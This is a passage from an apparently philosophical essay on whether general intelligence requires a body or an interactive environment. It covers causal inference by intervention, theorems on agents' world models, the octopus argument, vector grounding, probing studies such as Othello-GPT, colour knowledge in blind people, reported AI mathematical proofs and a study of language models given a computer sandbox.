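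The human also chooses the goal. In *Open Ended Intelligence The individuation of Intelligent Agents*, Weinbaum and Veitas (2015) criticise Legg and Hutter's definition for taking goals as given, and argue that general intelligence starts earlier, with forming or identifying the problems to be solved. The money-making agent does some of this, since it has to discover what customers want, but like many employees, it doesn't decide whether money is worth making. Even if the objection succeeds, it doesn't show that intelligence needs a body, because a robot can follow orders too. Weinbaum and Veitas describe intelligence as emerging in self-organising networks, which could presumably be digital.

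### Bandwidth and physical intuition

Another objection is that digital environments carry too little information. The physical world is continuous, and people have what the philosopher Michael Polanyi called tacit knowledge, which they get from physical experience and can't put into words.

Ma and Narayanan reply that, by the sampling theorem, a computer can reconstruct a continuous signal from separate samples if it takes them at more than twice the signal's highest frequency. For sounds of up to 20,000 cycles a second, slightly more than 40,000 samples a second is enough. They add that human senses are also limited, so people can't perceive finer detail beyond a certain resolution, and that pictures and sounds can convey what text leaves out.

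These replies show that a computer can record what a person would see or hear, but an environment also has to respond. A perfect recording of someone gripping a wet glass doesn't show what would have happened if they had gripped it harder. Predicting that requires a simulator that gets the friction right, and the sampling theorem doesn't help build one. Ma and Narayanan call this kind of problem practical rather than theoretical. They concede that artificial intelligence will probably arise first in systems with bodies, because a consistent simulated environment is so complex to create.

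They may have conceded more than they had to, since their own example doesn't involve a simulation. The internet is a real environment that already exists, and the agent's actions there lead to real refunds and complaints. Etzioni made a similar case in *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), which described a "softbot", a software robot for the Unix operating system. The softbot led his group to study how an agent can plan with incomplete information and keep planning while it acts, and it spared them much of the cost of experimenting with physical robots. Low bandwidth matters mainly when a digital environment stands in for a physical one, such as a kitchen.

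Physical intuition, the feel for how objects move and break, is a harder case. Ma and Narayanan first say that intelligence is mastery of one's own environment, so an agent in a digital environment doesn't need physical intuition. But that definition would also count a thermostat as intelligent. Legg and Hutter's definition, one of the five that Ma and Narayanan set out to satisfy, requires success in a *wide range* of environments, and excluding every physical one narrows that range considerably. Even work on a computer involves facts about objects. An agent that sells furniture online has to know that a large sofa won't fit through a narrow doorway, though it doesn't need to have moved one to know this.

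They also reply that a system could learn physical intuition from images and sound, as some AI systems have learned about gravity from visual input. They admit that this would be very inefficient and that a body may be the only practical way. Someone who counts physical tasks as part of general intelligence might therefore want a body involved in the training. That body needn't belong to the finished system, since one machine can learn from another's recordings.

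### Finding out what causes what

The best argument for acting rather than watching concerns causes. Suppose a website works half the time, and a status page shows a green light half the time. Let $X$ be 1 when the light is green and $Y$ be 1 when the website works, with each 0 otherwise. The two agree 80% of the time, so both are 1 40% of the time, both are 0 40% of the time, and each is 1 without the other 10% of the time.

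The light might control the website, through software that switches the site on when the light is green but gets it wrong 20% of the time. Or the light might only indicate whether the site works, and be wrong 20% of the time. Both explanations predict the same percentages, with the site working 80% of the time when the light is green, so someone who only watches could not find out which is true, however many times they checked.

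Now suppose an agent edits the page so that the light is green regardless of what it would otherwise have shown. Researchers write this as $do(X=1)$, to distinguish setting $X$ from observing it. If the light controls the website, the site now works with probability 0.8. If the light only indicates whether the site is working, the edit doesn't affect the site, which works with its usual probability of 0.5. Each success therefore multiplies the odds that the light controls the site by $0.8/0.5 = 1.6$, and each failure multiplies them by $0.2/0.5 = 0.4$. If the site works in 16 out of 20 independent trials, odds that started even become about 47 to 1 in favor of the light controlling the site.

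There is a third possibility, which is that something hidden, such as a faulty power supply, affects both. To rule that out, the agent also has to switch the website on and look at the light:

| What is true | Chance that $Y=1$ after setting $X$ to 1 | Chance that $X=1$ after setting $Y$ to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $X$ causes $Y$ | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| $Y$ causes $X$ | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Something hidden causes both | 0.5 | 0.5 |

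Observation can sometimes reveal more than this. If the website always failed a minute before the light changed, an observer would have a strong clue. But an agent generally learns more about causes if it can change things, and here it needed only a text editor to do that. The argument supports interaction, but not the claim that the agent needs a body.

### Learning from other people's experiments

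The learner may not have to do the interacting itself. An engineer who writes "I forced the light to green and the site stayed down" has recorded an intervention and its result. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, point out that the results in a scientific paper are still experimental for someone who only reads it. Much of the text on the internet describes people trying things, including scientists running experiments and programmers looking for bugs.

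Their experiments tested how far a passive learner can get. In one, the environment had five variables, A to E, and the causal links between them changed each time. The agent had five moves to experiment, enough to set each variable once, and then had to make one variable as large as possible. It learned only by imitating recordings of an expert program. D never affected E in these recordings, even indirectly. The researchers then tested the agent in cases where the strongest influence on E was D or a variable that acted through D. It scored close to the maximum. Its choices also matched the best possible ones more closely than they matched those of simpler strategies, such as relying on correlations or repeating whichever move had worked best so far.

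The agent had learned from recordings how to find out what causes what, but it still had to run its own experiments on each new set of causal links. In a follow-up test, observing without intervening was not enough. A passive learner can therefore acquire a method for discovering causes, but to apply it to an unfamiliar system, it must intervene or hear from someone who has.

Lampinen and colleagues found something similar in Chinchilla, a language model trained only to predict text. They described a game with objects of different colours, shapes and textures, in which one of these features secretly determined which object earned a reward. The player could change an object's colour, for example, to make it the odd one out, and then see whether choosing it earned the reward. The researchers gave the model four worked examples in which the secret feature was always one of the same two. The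 model could then solve games in which the secret feature was the third, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

The problems were small and tidy, and the recordings showed an expert experimenting almost perfectly, unlike most people on the internet. Lampinen and colleagues still expect agents to be more reliable if they also learn by acting. But their results count against Ma and Narayanan's claim that a program without interaction couldn't generalise beyond its training. Interaction seems to matter more for using an understanding of causality than for acquiring it.

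In *CausalNTP*, Arpit (2026) found a limit to passive learning that larger models and more data don't remove. In a lab notebook, for example, one value in ten might be wrong, and the scientist might have calculated some later values from the wrong ones. A model that learns to use the later values as clues will get better at predicting what the notebook contains, because those values reflect the mistakes, but worse at predicting what it should contain. Arpit proved this for an ideal predictor in an artificial world with known causes, and trained networks behaved the same way. Putting causes before effects in the training data wasn't enough to teach the networks to rely only on causes.

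Arpit's remedy, however, is further training on altered examples rather than interaction. In these examples, the misleading clues vary while the correct prediction stays the same. The problem therefore seems to lie in ordinary next-word prediction, and a learner may be able to overcome it without acting on anything.

### Does a capable agent need a model of its world?

Brooks suggested that a robot could keep looking at the world instead of relying on a stored model. But Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to achieve a wide enough range of goals that take several steps must have learned a model of its environment, even if nobody designed it to learn one. A model here is an estimate of $P_{ss'}(a)$, the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, for every action and pair of states.

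The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states under each action never change. The agent sees the whole state and doesn't choose its actions at random. Its goals are sequences of up to $n$ subgoals, or choices between such sequences, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance.

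The proof shows how to extract the probabilities by offering the agent choices. Suppose a button on a web page works 70% of the time, and an experimenter wants to discover this purely from the agent's behaviour:

1. The agent has to press the button ten times, and can aim either for at most $r$ successes or for more than $r$. It shows which it has chosen by its first action.
2. When $r$ is 6, the agent should aim for more than six, which has a 65% chance.
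3. When $r$ is 7, it should aim for at most seven, which has a 62% chance.
4. A perfect agent therefore switches when $r$ reaches 7, and the experimenter can infer that the button works about seven times in ten.

An agent without information about the button could switch at the right point only by luck. Imperfect agents reveal the probabilities less exactly, but if $p$ is the true probability, the error in the estimate is never more than

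$$\sqrt{\frac{2p(1-p)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For example, if the true probability is 0.5 and an agent does at least half as well as possible on goals of up to 101 subgoals, the error is at most 0.1. If the agent does equally well on goals of up to 10,001 subgoals, the error is at most 0.01. An agent that often fails must therefore still have an accurate model if it can pursue very long goals. An agent that optimizes only for the next step doesn't need an accurate model, because it can pick the best action without knowing any of the probabilities.

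Richens and colleagues also tried the method on an agent in an artificial environment with 20 states and five actions. The agent failed completely at some goals, which violated the theorem's assumptions, but they still recovered a fairly accurate model of the environment. The model became more accurate as the agent learned to achieve longer goals. The agent had learned from records of random actions rather than from actions it chose.

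The theorem applies equally to agents with and without bodies. It shows that the agent's behaviour contains enough information to reconstruct the environment's rules, but not that the agent uses this information to plan. It also covers a wide range of goals in only one environment. An agent that could do anything on a shopping website would need a model of the website, but not of a kitchen. Even with that model, it might not know what causes what. If none of its actions could set the status light or the website separately, the probabilities would fit either direction of causation, and the agent could achieve its goals without knowing which was right. But if someone changed the environment, for example by replacing the light, the agent would need to know.

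Real environments also hide much of their state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment and to agents that sometimes act at random. The theorem covers agents that act at random only if they do more than half as well as possible, because otherwise they could choose between the two goals by tossing a coin and reveal nothing. Cifuentes warns that the result might fail if agents also had to be quick.

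The extension holds only when the goals concern the real state of the environment. If they concern only what the agent observes, the agent doesn't need a model of what produces those observations. An agent whose goal is for a web page to show "delivered" doesn't need to know whether the spray arm has arrived.

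## How far does learning from text go?

One way to test whether intelligence needs a body or an interactive environment is to train a system on text alone and see what it can't do. Some linguists expected such a system to fail at anything that depends on what words mean, and their best-known argument is a thought experiment about an octopus.

### The octopus on the cable

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very intelligent octopus taps the underwater cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is good at spotting patterns and eventually learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place.

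The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks what B thinks, the octopus can't try them out, because it doesn't know what "rope" or "coconut" refers to. It replies "Cool idea, great job!", as B often did to similar messages, and A may well be satisfied. But when a bear chases A, who has only a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus can't give a useful answer.

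Bender and Koller define meaning as the relation between expressions and what people intend to communicate with them. These intentions concern something outside language. They conclude that a learner that sees only the expressions can't learn the relation, however much text it gets, because it sees only one side. They also predict that such a learner would fail a sufficiently sensitive test. As with Harnad's dictionary, the prediction about ability matters more for general intelligence than the claim about meaning.

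The prediction held for an early language model but has fared worse since. In 2019 Bender and Koller sent a version of the bear message to GPT-2, which answered "You're not going to get away with this!" In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière pointed out that language models by then often gave plausible answers to questions like the one about the catapult. The comparison is a little unfair, because the octopus has overheard two people chatting, whereas a language model has read a great deal of what people have written about bears. But Bender and Koller said that the amount of text didn't matter. They argued that people always have new things to say, so a learner without meaning would have to memorise infinitely many replies. This argument overlooks learners that generalise. Rothschild notes in *Language and Thought* (2024) that there isn't enough text in the world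 for models to succeed by copying alone.

In Bender and Koller's stricter example, a model learns from all the Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, but never sees a program run. They thought the model would have no way to learn what a new program does. Colleagues pointed out that the code includes unit tests, which state the output a program should give for a particular input. Bender and Koller agreed that a learner could get at meaning through these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise and interpret them. That condition seems too strong. Ordinary training already rewards a model for working out what a program does, because this helps it predict the expected output when a test appears in the next line of a file.

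They also point to how children learn. Babies in English-speaking homes can pick up Mandarin speech sounds from a person who interacts with them but not from Mandarin television, and Dutch children who chose to watch German programmes didn't learn German from them. These studies are evidence about how children learn, but language models learned to write fluent German from text, so it is possible to become able to use a language without learning it as children do.

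### Can a vector refer to anything?

A language model represents each piece of text as a *vector*, a long list of numbers, and calculates new vectors from it. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether these vectors can be about dogs or rainstorms, or whether they have meaning only because people interpret them. They distinguish five things that researchers have called grounding. In four of these, a system connects a word to sensations, to other words, to a conversation partner's use of it, or to a store of facts. These four connect one representation to another, which leaves open how any representation connects to the world. They therefore concentrate on the fifth, *referential grounding*, the connection between a representation and the thing it represents.

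The published version, *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), sets two conditions for it:

1. The system's internal state carries information about the thing, through some chain of causes. Smoke carries information about fire in this way.
2. A history of selection, through evolution or learning, has given the state the job of carrying that information. Some cells in the brain's visual system have the job of detecting edges, so they are wrong if they fire when there is no edge. Smoke has no such job and can't be wrong about fire.

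The information can reach a language model through the people whose writing it learned from, as Chalmers also thinks. Unlike a person, the model depends on such testimony for everything, but Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think this stops its words from referring to things.

Selection is harder, because whether a next-word prediction succeeds depends on the text, not the world. Their main answer is that developers train chatbots further by rewarding answers that people rate as truthful, and whether an answer is truthful does depend on the world.

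The argument is weaker when human raters decide the score. If most of them believe that the Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon, training will reward a model for saying so, and the job of the resulting internal states may be to track what raters believe. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that a representation can do its job badly, since many prey animals see predators that aren't there. That explains how a state can be about the truth and still often be wrong, but not why its job is to track the truth rather than opinion. The argument works better when the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as whether a program passes a test.

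Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, agrees that referential grounding is the kind that matters but holds that the problem remains unsolved. Wojciech Kryszak, commenting on a summary by Coelho Mollo and Millière, raised the simpler worry that engineers also tune the internal states of an ordinary industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. If this is enough for reference, such controllers refer to things too. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that, because they don't claim that a system whose states refer has a mind or understands anything, which makes their conclusion easier to believe but less exciting.

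In one thought experiment, implants record everything that millions of people sense and do throughout their lives, and a network learns to predict the recordings. The network would connect "football" with the sight of a pitch and the feeling of kicking, but like a language model, it would only have learned to predict records of other people's experience. A language model would also gain nothing merely from being attached to a robot whose movements a separate program controlled. Some newer robot models are different, because sensing, acting and succeeding all shape the same internal states during training. On this account, a body can help a system refer to things in the world, but isn't required.

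### Maps and boards inside a model

Experiments can test whether a model's internal vector for Paris contains information about where Paris is, although whether the vector refers to Paris is partly a matter of definition. Researchers test for this information with a *probe*, a simple formula that estimates a fact from the model's internal vectors.

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, gave tens of thousands of place names to Llama 2, a family of language models that had learned from text. They recorded the vector $h$ that the model produced for each name, and fitted a linear probe

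$$\hat{y} = Wh + b$$

where $\hat{y}$ is the predicted latitude and longitude, and $W$ and $b$ are numbers chosen to fit some of the places. They then tested the probe on the others. They measured its success by $R^2$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always guessing the average location. For places around the world, the largest model reached an $R^2$ of about 0.91. It did much worse on places within New York City. Similar probes could estimate when historical figures had died.

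A probe this simple can't store the geographic information itself, so the information must be in the vectors. Earlier studies found something similar for colour. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe a 2022 study in which Patel and Pavlick gave the language model GPT-3 some colour names with the numbers a screen uses to display them, then asked for the numbers for other names. It did well, which suggests that it had learned from text roughly how colours relate to each other. Unlike smaller models, GPT-3 could also learn directions such as left and north in small grids made of text characters, and apply them to rotated grids.

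None of this shows that a model uses the information, and having the right pattern of relations doesn't settle what the pattern refers to. An unlabelled diagram of the London Underground could equally be a diagram of a drainage system. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept this, which is why they need their other conditions.

The board game Othello provides a better test of use. Players take turns to put discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move flips some of the opponent's discs to the player's colour. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves. It saw only lists of moves, such as "E3" and "D3", and nothing in its training described a board, discs or the rules. After training, only 0.01% of its predicted moves were illegal. When the researchers removed every game that began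 with one particular opening and trained the network again, it still predicted legal moves in those games, so it hadn't just memorised games.

A probe predicted from the network's vectors whether each square was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7%, compared with 26% for an untrained network. That probe was nonlinear, so it might have computed part of the answer itself. But in 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe also worked if it classified pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

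Li and colleagues then changed the vectors partway through a game so that they encoded a different board, for example one with a disc flipped. The network's predictions changed to suit the new board, with an average of 0.12 errors under the new board's rules, compared with 2.68 without the change. The method worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. So the network had an internal board and used it to predict moves. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat cases like this as their best evidence that predicting text can sometimes be enough for reference, because tracking the board helps the network predict moves.

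These experiments are several years old and used much weaker models than current ones. Later work has confirmed the basic finding and shown its limits. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game and again found the layout of the board inside them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on the orbits of simulated planets. It predicted the orbits well, but when they trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets, its answers didn't follow Newton's law of gravity. Their Othello networks also tended to treat different boards alike if the same moves were legal on both.

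A network that learns by prediction therefore seems to learn as much about the world as its predictions require, which may be less than its success suggests. This fits Richens and colleagues' theorem, in which an agent that looks only one step ahead needn't have an accurate model of the world. Predicting ordinary text requires more knowledge of the world than predicting Othello moves, because an engineer, a commuter and a historian may all have written about the same bridge.

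Bender and Koller also imagined a model that had learned from English text and a pile of photographs, with nothing to connect the two, and thought it patently unfair to ask the model how many dogs in a picture were jumping. In *It's a (Blind) Match!*, Schnaus, Araslanov and Cremers (2025) took vectors for images from vision models and vectors for words from language models, and tried to pair them using only the distances within each set. If "cat" is closer to "dog" than to "lorry", the same should be true of the pictures. This was enough to find the right pairs for many small sets of categories. Counting jumping dogs is much harder, but text and pictures evidently have enough structure in common for a learner to start connecting them without labels.

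### What blind people know about colour

People born blind learn about colour from others, much as a language model does. The philosopher John Locke thought they might pick up isolated facts, such as that marigolds are yellow, without really understanding colour.

In *Shared Understanding of Color among Sighted and Blind Adults*, Kim, Aheimer and colleagues (2021) found that blind people were less likely than sighted people to say that bananas are yellow or that stop signs are red. But both groups expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be the same colour more often than two cars. They also made similar predictions about imaginary objects and gave similar explanations, for example that the colour of a stop sign has a purpose. Blind people had learned more from language about how colour works than about which things are which colour.

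*Knowledge of Animal Appearance among Sighted and Blind Adults* (2019), an earlier study by Kim, Elli and Bedny from the same laboratory, reports that 20 blind people largely agreed with sighted people about animals' size, shape and skin texture but disagreed about colour. If blind people learned by remembering descriptions, we would expect them to do well on colour, because sighted people found it easiest to describe. The blind participants seemed instead to work out an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it was and where it lived. A bat, for example, is textured like a mouse but shaped like a bird. Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan replied that the information might also come from patterns in language, since similarity scores calculated from text partly predicted how people had judged the animals. Under either explanation, people can learn a lot about how things look without having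 seen anything.

Blind people still learn through their bodies, though. They learn about shape by touch and about distance by walking, and they can ask what a word means while holding the object. Someone who works out that a bat feels like a mouse may well have touched a similar animal, such as a hamster. Blind people also have whatever evolution built into human brains. The studies show that language and the other senses together can make up for much of what sight would have taught, but not that language could replace all the senses at once.

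Language models come closer to that case, and they show some of the expected gaps. *Large Language Models without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (Xu et al., 2025) compared models' ratings of about 4,400 words with people's. The models agreed with people most on features such as how pleasant a word's meaning is, less on sensory features, and least on features related to moving the body. Models that had also learned from images came closer to people on visual features. Text apparently conveys less about what kicking a ball feels like than about whether it is fun, and some of what is missing could matter for physical tasks.

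### A proof about needles

Text conveys much more about mathematics. In August 2024, while drafting his chapter, Rothschild counted the careful reasoning needed for logic and mathematics among language models' notable weaknesses. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced a proof of the local smoothing conjecture.

The mathematician Christopher Sogge proposed the local smoothing conjecture in 1991. Roughly, it is the idea that waves can focus very sharply only for a short time, so they are usually far less concentrated than at their peak. It implies the Kakeya conjecture, which is related to rotating an infinitely thin needle while sweeping out as little area as possible (Hindustan Times, *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*). Mathematicians had proved local smoothing in two dimensions in 2019 and the Kakeya conjecture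 in three dimensions in 2025. OpenAI's models proved both in every dimension. A Chinese news report, 杨 (2026), *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破*, reports that the key was a newly constructed auxiliary differential equation. OpenAI obtained the proof on 18 October and the next day finished a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step.

This is strong evidence against the idea that all intelligent behaviour needs a body. Finding the proof took intelligence by any ordinary standard, and the models that found it had never turned a needle. The cognitive scientists George Lakoff and Rafael Núñez argued in *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000) that people build mathematical ideas out of bodily experience, such as collecting objects and moving along a path. They may be right, but the models could evidently learn those ideas from people and take them further than people had, without bodily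 experience of their own.

Someone who thinks intelligence requires a body can still argue, as Tan and Jaiswal already do, that *general* intelligence requires one. A proof about waves doesn't show whether a model could load a dishwasher. But mathematical research used to be an obvious example of what general intelligence was for, and language models also write, program and converse. If a body is needed only for physical tasks, the claim is much less surprising.

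OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how the company solved a famous problem about the motion of fluids using AI agents. The proof isn't evidence against a requirement for feedback, because the agents got plenty of it. The successful group had about 10,000 agents working at once. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and send each other messages, and OpenAI's staff used another AI tool to pass useful insights between groups. An agent that runs a calculation to test a formula and sees that the formula is wrong is acting in an environment and observing the result. The agents found the proof after about 88 hours. Lean was then used to confirm it, which took another 17 hours and played no part in guiding the search.

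That was a different problem, and the system may have worked differently in October. But OpenAI's models would have had feedback even if they had written the whole proof without running any code, because developers train such models partly by trial and error. This doesn't prove that feedback was necessary either. To find out, someone would have to train a comparable model without feedback and give it the same problem.

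### Text alone, or text and something else?

The same difficulty affects most evidence from recent models. Developers now train them on images as well as text, and also have them act in digital environments during training. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that models have become more capable over the same few years that they have become better at handling other kinds of input and more likely to use tools. A model's success in 2026 therefore can't be credited to text alone. The clearest evidence about learning from text comes from older systems such as GPT-3, Llama 2 and Chinchilla, which were much less capable.

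Text does seem to have contributed a great deal. Rothschild argues that only systems with extensive training on language can reason across many subjects, such as location, number and what other people want. He attributes this to language leaving out most of the detail. Thirty seconds of very low-quality video takes up about 2.5 megabytes, nearly as much as the whole of *War and Peace*, which takes up about 3. A network that learns from video has to predict every small visual change, while one that learns from a novel gets the facts the author thought worth mentioning. Developers have also spent enormous sums on language models, which might explain part of the difference, though Rothschild doubts that other systems fall short merely because their designers had narrower aims.

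Even if text gave models their breadth, training on images and practising tasks may have given them abilities that more text would not. But this doesn't show that general intelligence requires a body, because a model can learn from photographs other people took and can practise writing programs without hands. Recordings of robots at work are harder to classify, since a model that learns from them is using experience that came from a robot's body rather than a person's.

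## Does access to a computer make a language model more capable?

Developers train current models on text, images and practice together, so it's impossible to tell from the models' success what an environment adds. A cleaner comparison is to test one trained model on the same questions with and without a computer. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Computer Environments Elicit General Agentic Intelligence in LLMs*, using seven large language models (LLMs) and six kinds of task. The tasks excluded programming, where computers had already proved useful to models.

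The computer was a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual machine in which a model can run commands and keep files. It had the programming language Python, some scientific software and an internet connection. The model had tools for running commands, creating and editing files, and ending the session. It wrote a command, saw the result and wrote the next one, until it either said it had finished or reached 100 turns. The harness then collected the model's answer from a file.

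In one recorded session, the model had to write three sentences about medieval history that had the same number of characters and no words in common. Language models are bad at counting characters, so it wrote a short script to count them. The sentences in its first attempt had 90, 95 and 91 characters, and two of them contained "the". After several more turns, it wrote a program that tried many combinations of ready-made sentences and found 363 combinations that met both conditions.

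In another session, a chemistry question gave only the names of some compounds. The model installed a chemistry package, which failed to load because of a version conflict. It then found and installed a different program that turns chemical names into molecular structures.

Because the models could go online, the researchers reworded the questions to make the answers harder to look up, and they read a sample of the sessions to check. The table shows how many percentage points each model's score changed when it had the sandbox.

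| Model | Maths | Physics | Chemistry | Biomedicine | Long documents | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | +6.6 | +5.8 | +1.1 | +1.0 | +1.3 | +12.7 |
| GPT-5 | +10.1 | +4.8 | +0.5 | −6.8 | +0.5 | +7.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | +7.9 | +7.6 | +1.1 | +2.8 | +3.0 | +14.4 |
| MiniMax-M2 | +5.0 | +5.5 | +14.4 | +2.0 | +6.2 | −11.7 |
| Kimi K2 | +4.2 | +1.7 | +3.2 | −5.0 | +1.5 | +3.7 |
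| Qwen3-Coder | +15.5 | +5.0 | +5.3 | +3.8 | −0.7 | +5.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | −13.5 | +2.7 | −7.1 | −0.8 | +1.9 | −4.7 |

Scores rose in 34 of the 42 comparisons, but some gains were tiny. GPT-5's gain in chemistry was about two questions out of 450. The mathematics test had only 30 problems, though each model attempted every problem 16 times.

Cheng and colleagues suggest measuring how well a model works with a computer by how much the sandbox raises its score. This would be unfair to strong models, which have less room to improve. Qwen3-Coder's maths score rose 15.5 points, from 26.0% to 41.5%, which removed about a fifth of its errors. GPT-5's rose only 10.1 points, from 87.8% to 97.9%, but this removed more than four-fifths of its errors.

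### Why some models did worse

Qwen3-4B, the smallest model, mostly did worse with a computer because it couldn't use one effectively. It took an average of 23.7 turns per task, compared with 12.6 for the other models, but got less done. Fetching something from outside the sandbox, handling files and running substantial calculations each took up fewer than 3% of its turns, while the other models handled files in 21% of theirs and ran calculations in about 13%.

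That doesn't explain why GPT-5 lost 6.8 points in biomedicine. One possible cause is the sandbox instructions, which required the model to write and run code instead of just thinking about the answer, and prohibited it from just writing down an answer such as "A". The biomedical questions were multiple choice. Remembering which drug treats a disease requires no calculation, and writing a program won't help a model remember it. The researchers adjusted the instructions slightly for each subject, so this may not fully explain the drop, but the sandbox scores reflect a change of instructions as well as the addition of a computer.

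### Practising with a computer

Cheng and colleagues also trained two of the models in the sandbox by *reinforcement learning*, which is trial and error guided by a score. The tasks were ordinary reading exercises based on texts such as encyclopedia entries, fiction and news. The researchers put the texts in files, sometimes among unrelated ones, so the model had to find what it needed. For comparison, they trained other copies of the models on the same kind of exercises without a computer.

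Training with a computer raised Qwen3-4B's maths score in the sandbox from 32.5% to 53.3%, while a copy trained without one reached only 33.1%. The model trained with a computer also stopped acting aimlessly and took an average of 7.0 turns per task.

More surprisingly, it did better even without the sandbox. Its maths score rose from 46.0% to 51.0%, while the copy trained on text alone scored 48.5%. In the other five subjects, its score rose by two points at most. Qwen3-Coder's results without the sandbox were more mixed. It gained 3.8 points in maths and 4.2 in biomedicine but lost 3.0 in following instructions, and the copy trained on text alone scored higher in three of the six subjects.

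The researchers think that practice with feedback taught the models to organise and check their reasoning. Qwen3-4B's answers contained an average of 20 phrases such as "let's verify" before training and 37 after. But Qwen3-Coder used hardly any such phrases before or after training, and its maths score improved almost as much. It used more headings and lists after training, which might reflect more methodical reasoning or just a change in formatting.

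If the effect is real, practising in an environment can help a model acquire intelligence, and the model can keep some of the benefit after it loses access, much as someone who learned arithmetic with an abacus can still add without one. The effect was modest, though, and both models could do a lot before they practised in the sandbox.

### Where does the gain come from?

The study shows that a computer is useful to a capable model, but it doesn't show that the model needs one to be intelligent. GPT-5 solved most of the maths problems without a computer. Similarly, people do sums better with a calculator but could do them before calculators existed.

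The study also doesn't show which part of having a computer helps. It might be exact calculation (which a pocket calculator could provide), looking things up, storing information, or seeing what an action did and correcting it. When people say that intelligence needs an environment, they usually mean the last of these.

Calculation probably accounts for much of the gain in maths. The stronger models ran calculations in 43% of their maths turns, more than in any other subject. The problems came from a competition in which every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program can sometimes find the answer by trying every possibility. The models also often processed more text with the sandbox, which may have given them more chance to reason. Extra text can't be the only explanation, because Kimi K2 processed about 40% less text in maths with the sandbox and still gained 4.2 points.

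To separate the possible causes, researchers could give the same model the same instructions and the same limit on how much it can write, but restrict the sandbox in different ways:

- For *calculation*, the model writes a single program, and the program's output becomes its answer.
- For *lookup*, it can search and read web pages but can't run programs.
- For *memory*, it can save notes and reread them but can't do anything else.
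- For *feedback*, it has the full sandbox but has to write all its commands in advance, without seeing any results.

Comparing the last version with the ordinary sandbox would show what feedback adds. Without feedback, the model that wrote about medieval history might still have succeeded if it had thought of its search program straight away, but the model whose chemistry package failed to load would have been stuck.

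In an experiment that resembles a test of memory, Cheng and colleagues gave models with the sandbox long documents either in the question or as files. Claude scored 11.9% with the documents in the question and 61.8% with them in files. Without the sandbox, it scored 60.5% with the documents in the question, so the files mostly removed a problem that the sandbox had created. The likely cause is a cap on session length of about 131,000 *tokens*, the short pieces of text that models read and write. The documents took up about 100,000 of these, which left little room for work. Storing documents in files did greatly reduce how much the models had to read. Qwen3-Coder used about 103,000 tokens per question without the sandbox and 13,000 with it, although its score was slightly lower with the sandbox.

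Some tasks require a computer. Cheng and colleagues had models produce a clickable map for a trip to Tokyo, a conference poster, an 11-second birthday video and a piano piece, and they say that a language model alone couldn't have done this. It certainly couldn't have produced a video file, but that may be because it lacks equipment rather than intelligence, since a composer without a piano can still write music. The researchers concede that the video was simple and the music was not very expressive.

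### Learning from experience

A stronger claim for interaction is that AI will need it to surpass people. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, argue roughly as follows:

1. Imitating people has made language models competent at a huge range of tasks, but new theorems and inventions aren't in the data to imitate.
2. Having people rate a model's answers doesn't solve this, because the model can't learn a strategy that the raters fail to appreciate.
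3. A system that acts and measures the results can discover things that nobody knew, and the data it produces gets better as the system does.
4. So systems that go far beyond people will have to learn mainly from their own experience.

Silver and Sutton imagine a model trained on human thought from 5,000 years ago, which might explain physical events by spirits. One trained on the thought of 300 years ago would use Newton's physics. People got past each way of thinking by testing it against the world. Without such tests, they say, an AI would be an echo chamber for what people already believe.

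Silver and Sutton's main example is AlphaProof, a mathematics program from Google DeepMind. It started from about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated another 100 million by trial and error, using software that checks whether each step is valid. It then reached the standard of a medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The proof checker is an environment AlphaProof can interact with without anything resembling a body. Silver and Sutton also want agents to learn from the physical world, but they expect this to happen through digital connections, for example by operating a telescope remotely. They also point out that physical experience is slow. Recruiting patients for a drug trial takes longer than checking millions of proofs by computer.

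The argument doesn't show that a system trained on human data is limited to human abilities. Nobody has read everything, so a system that learned only from text might combine two people's findings into a discovery that neither had made. Lampinen and colleagues showed that a passive system can also learn how to experiment from records of other people's experiments. Silver and Sutton themselves say only that imitation alone "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence in many important areas.

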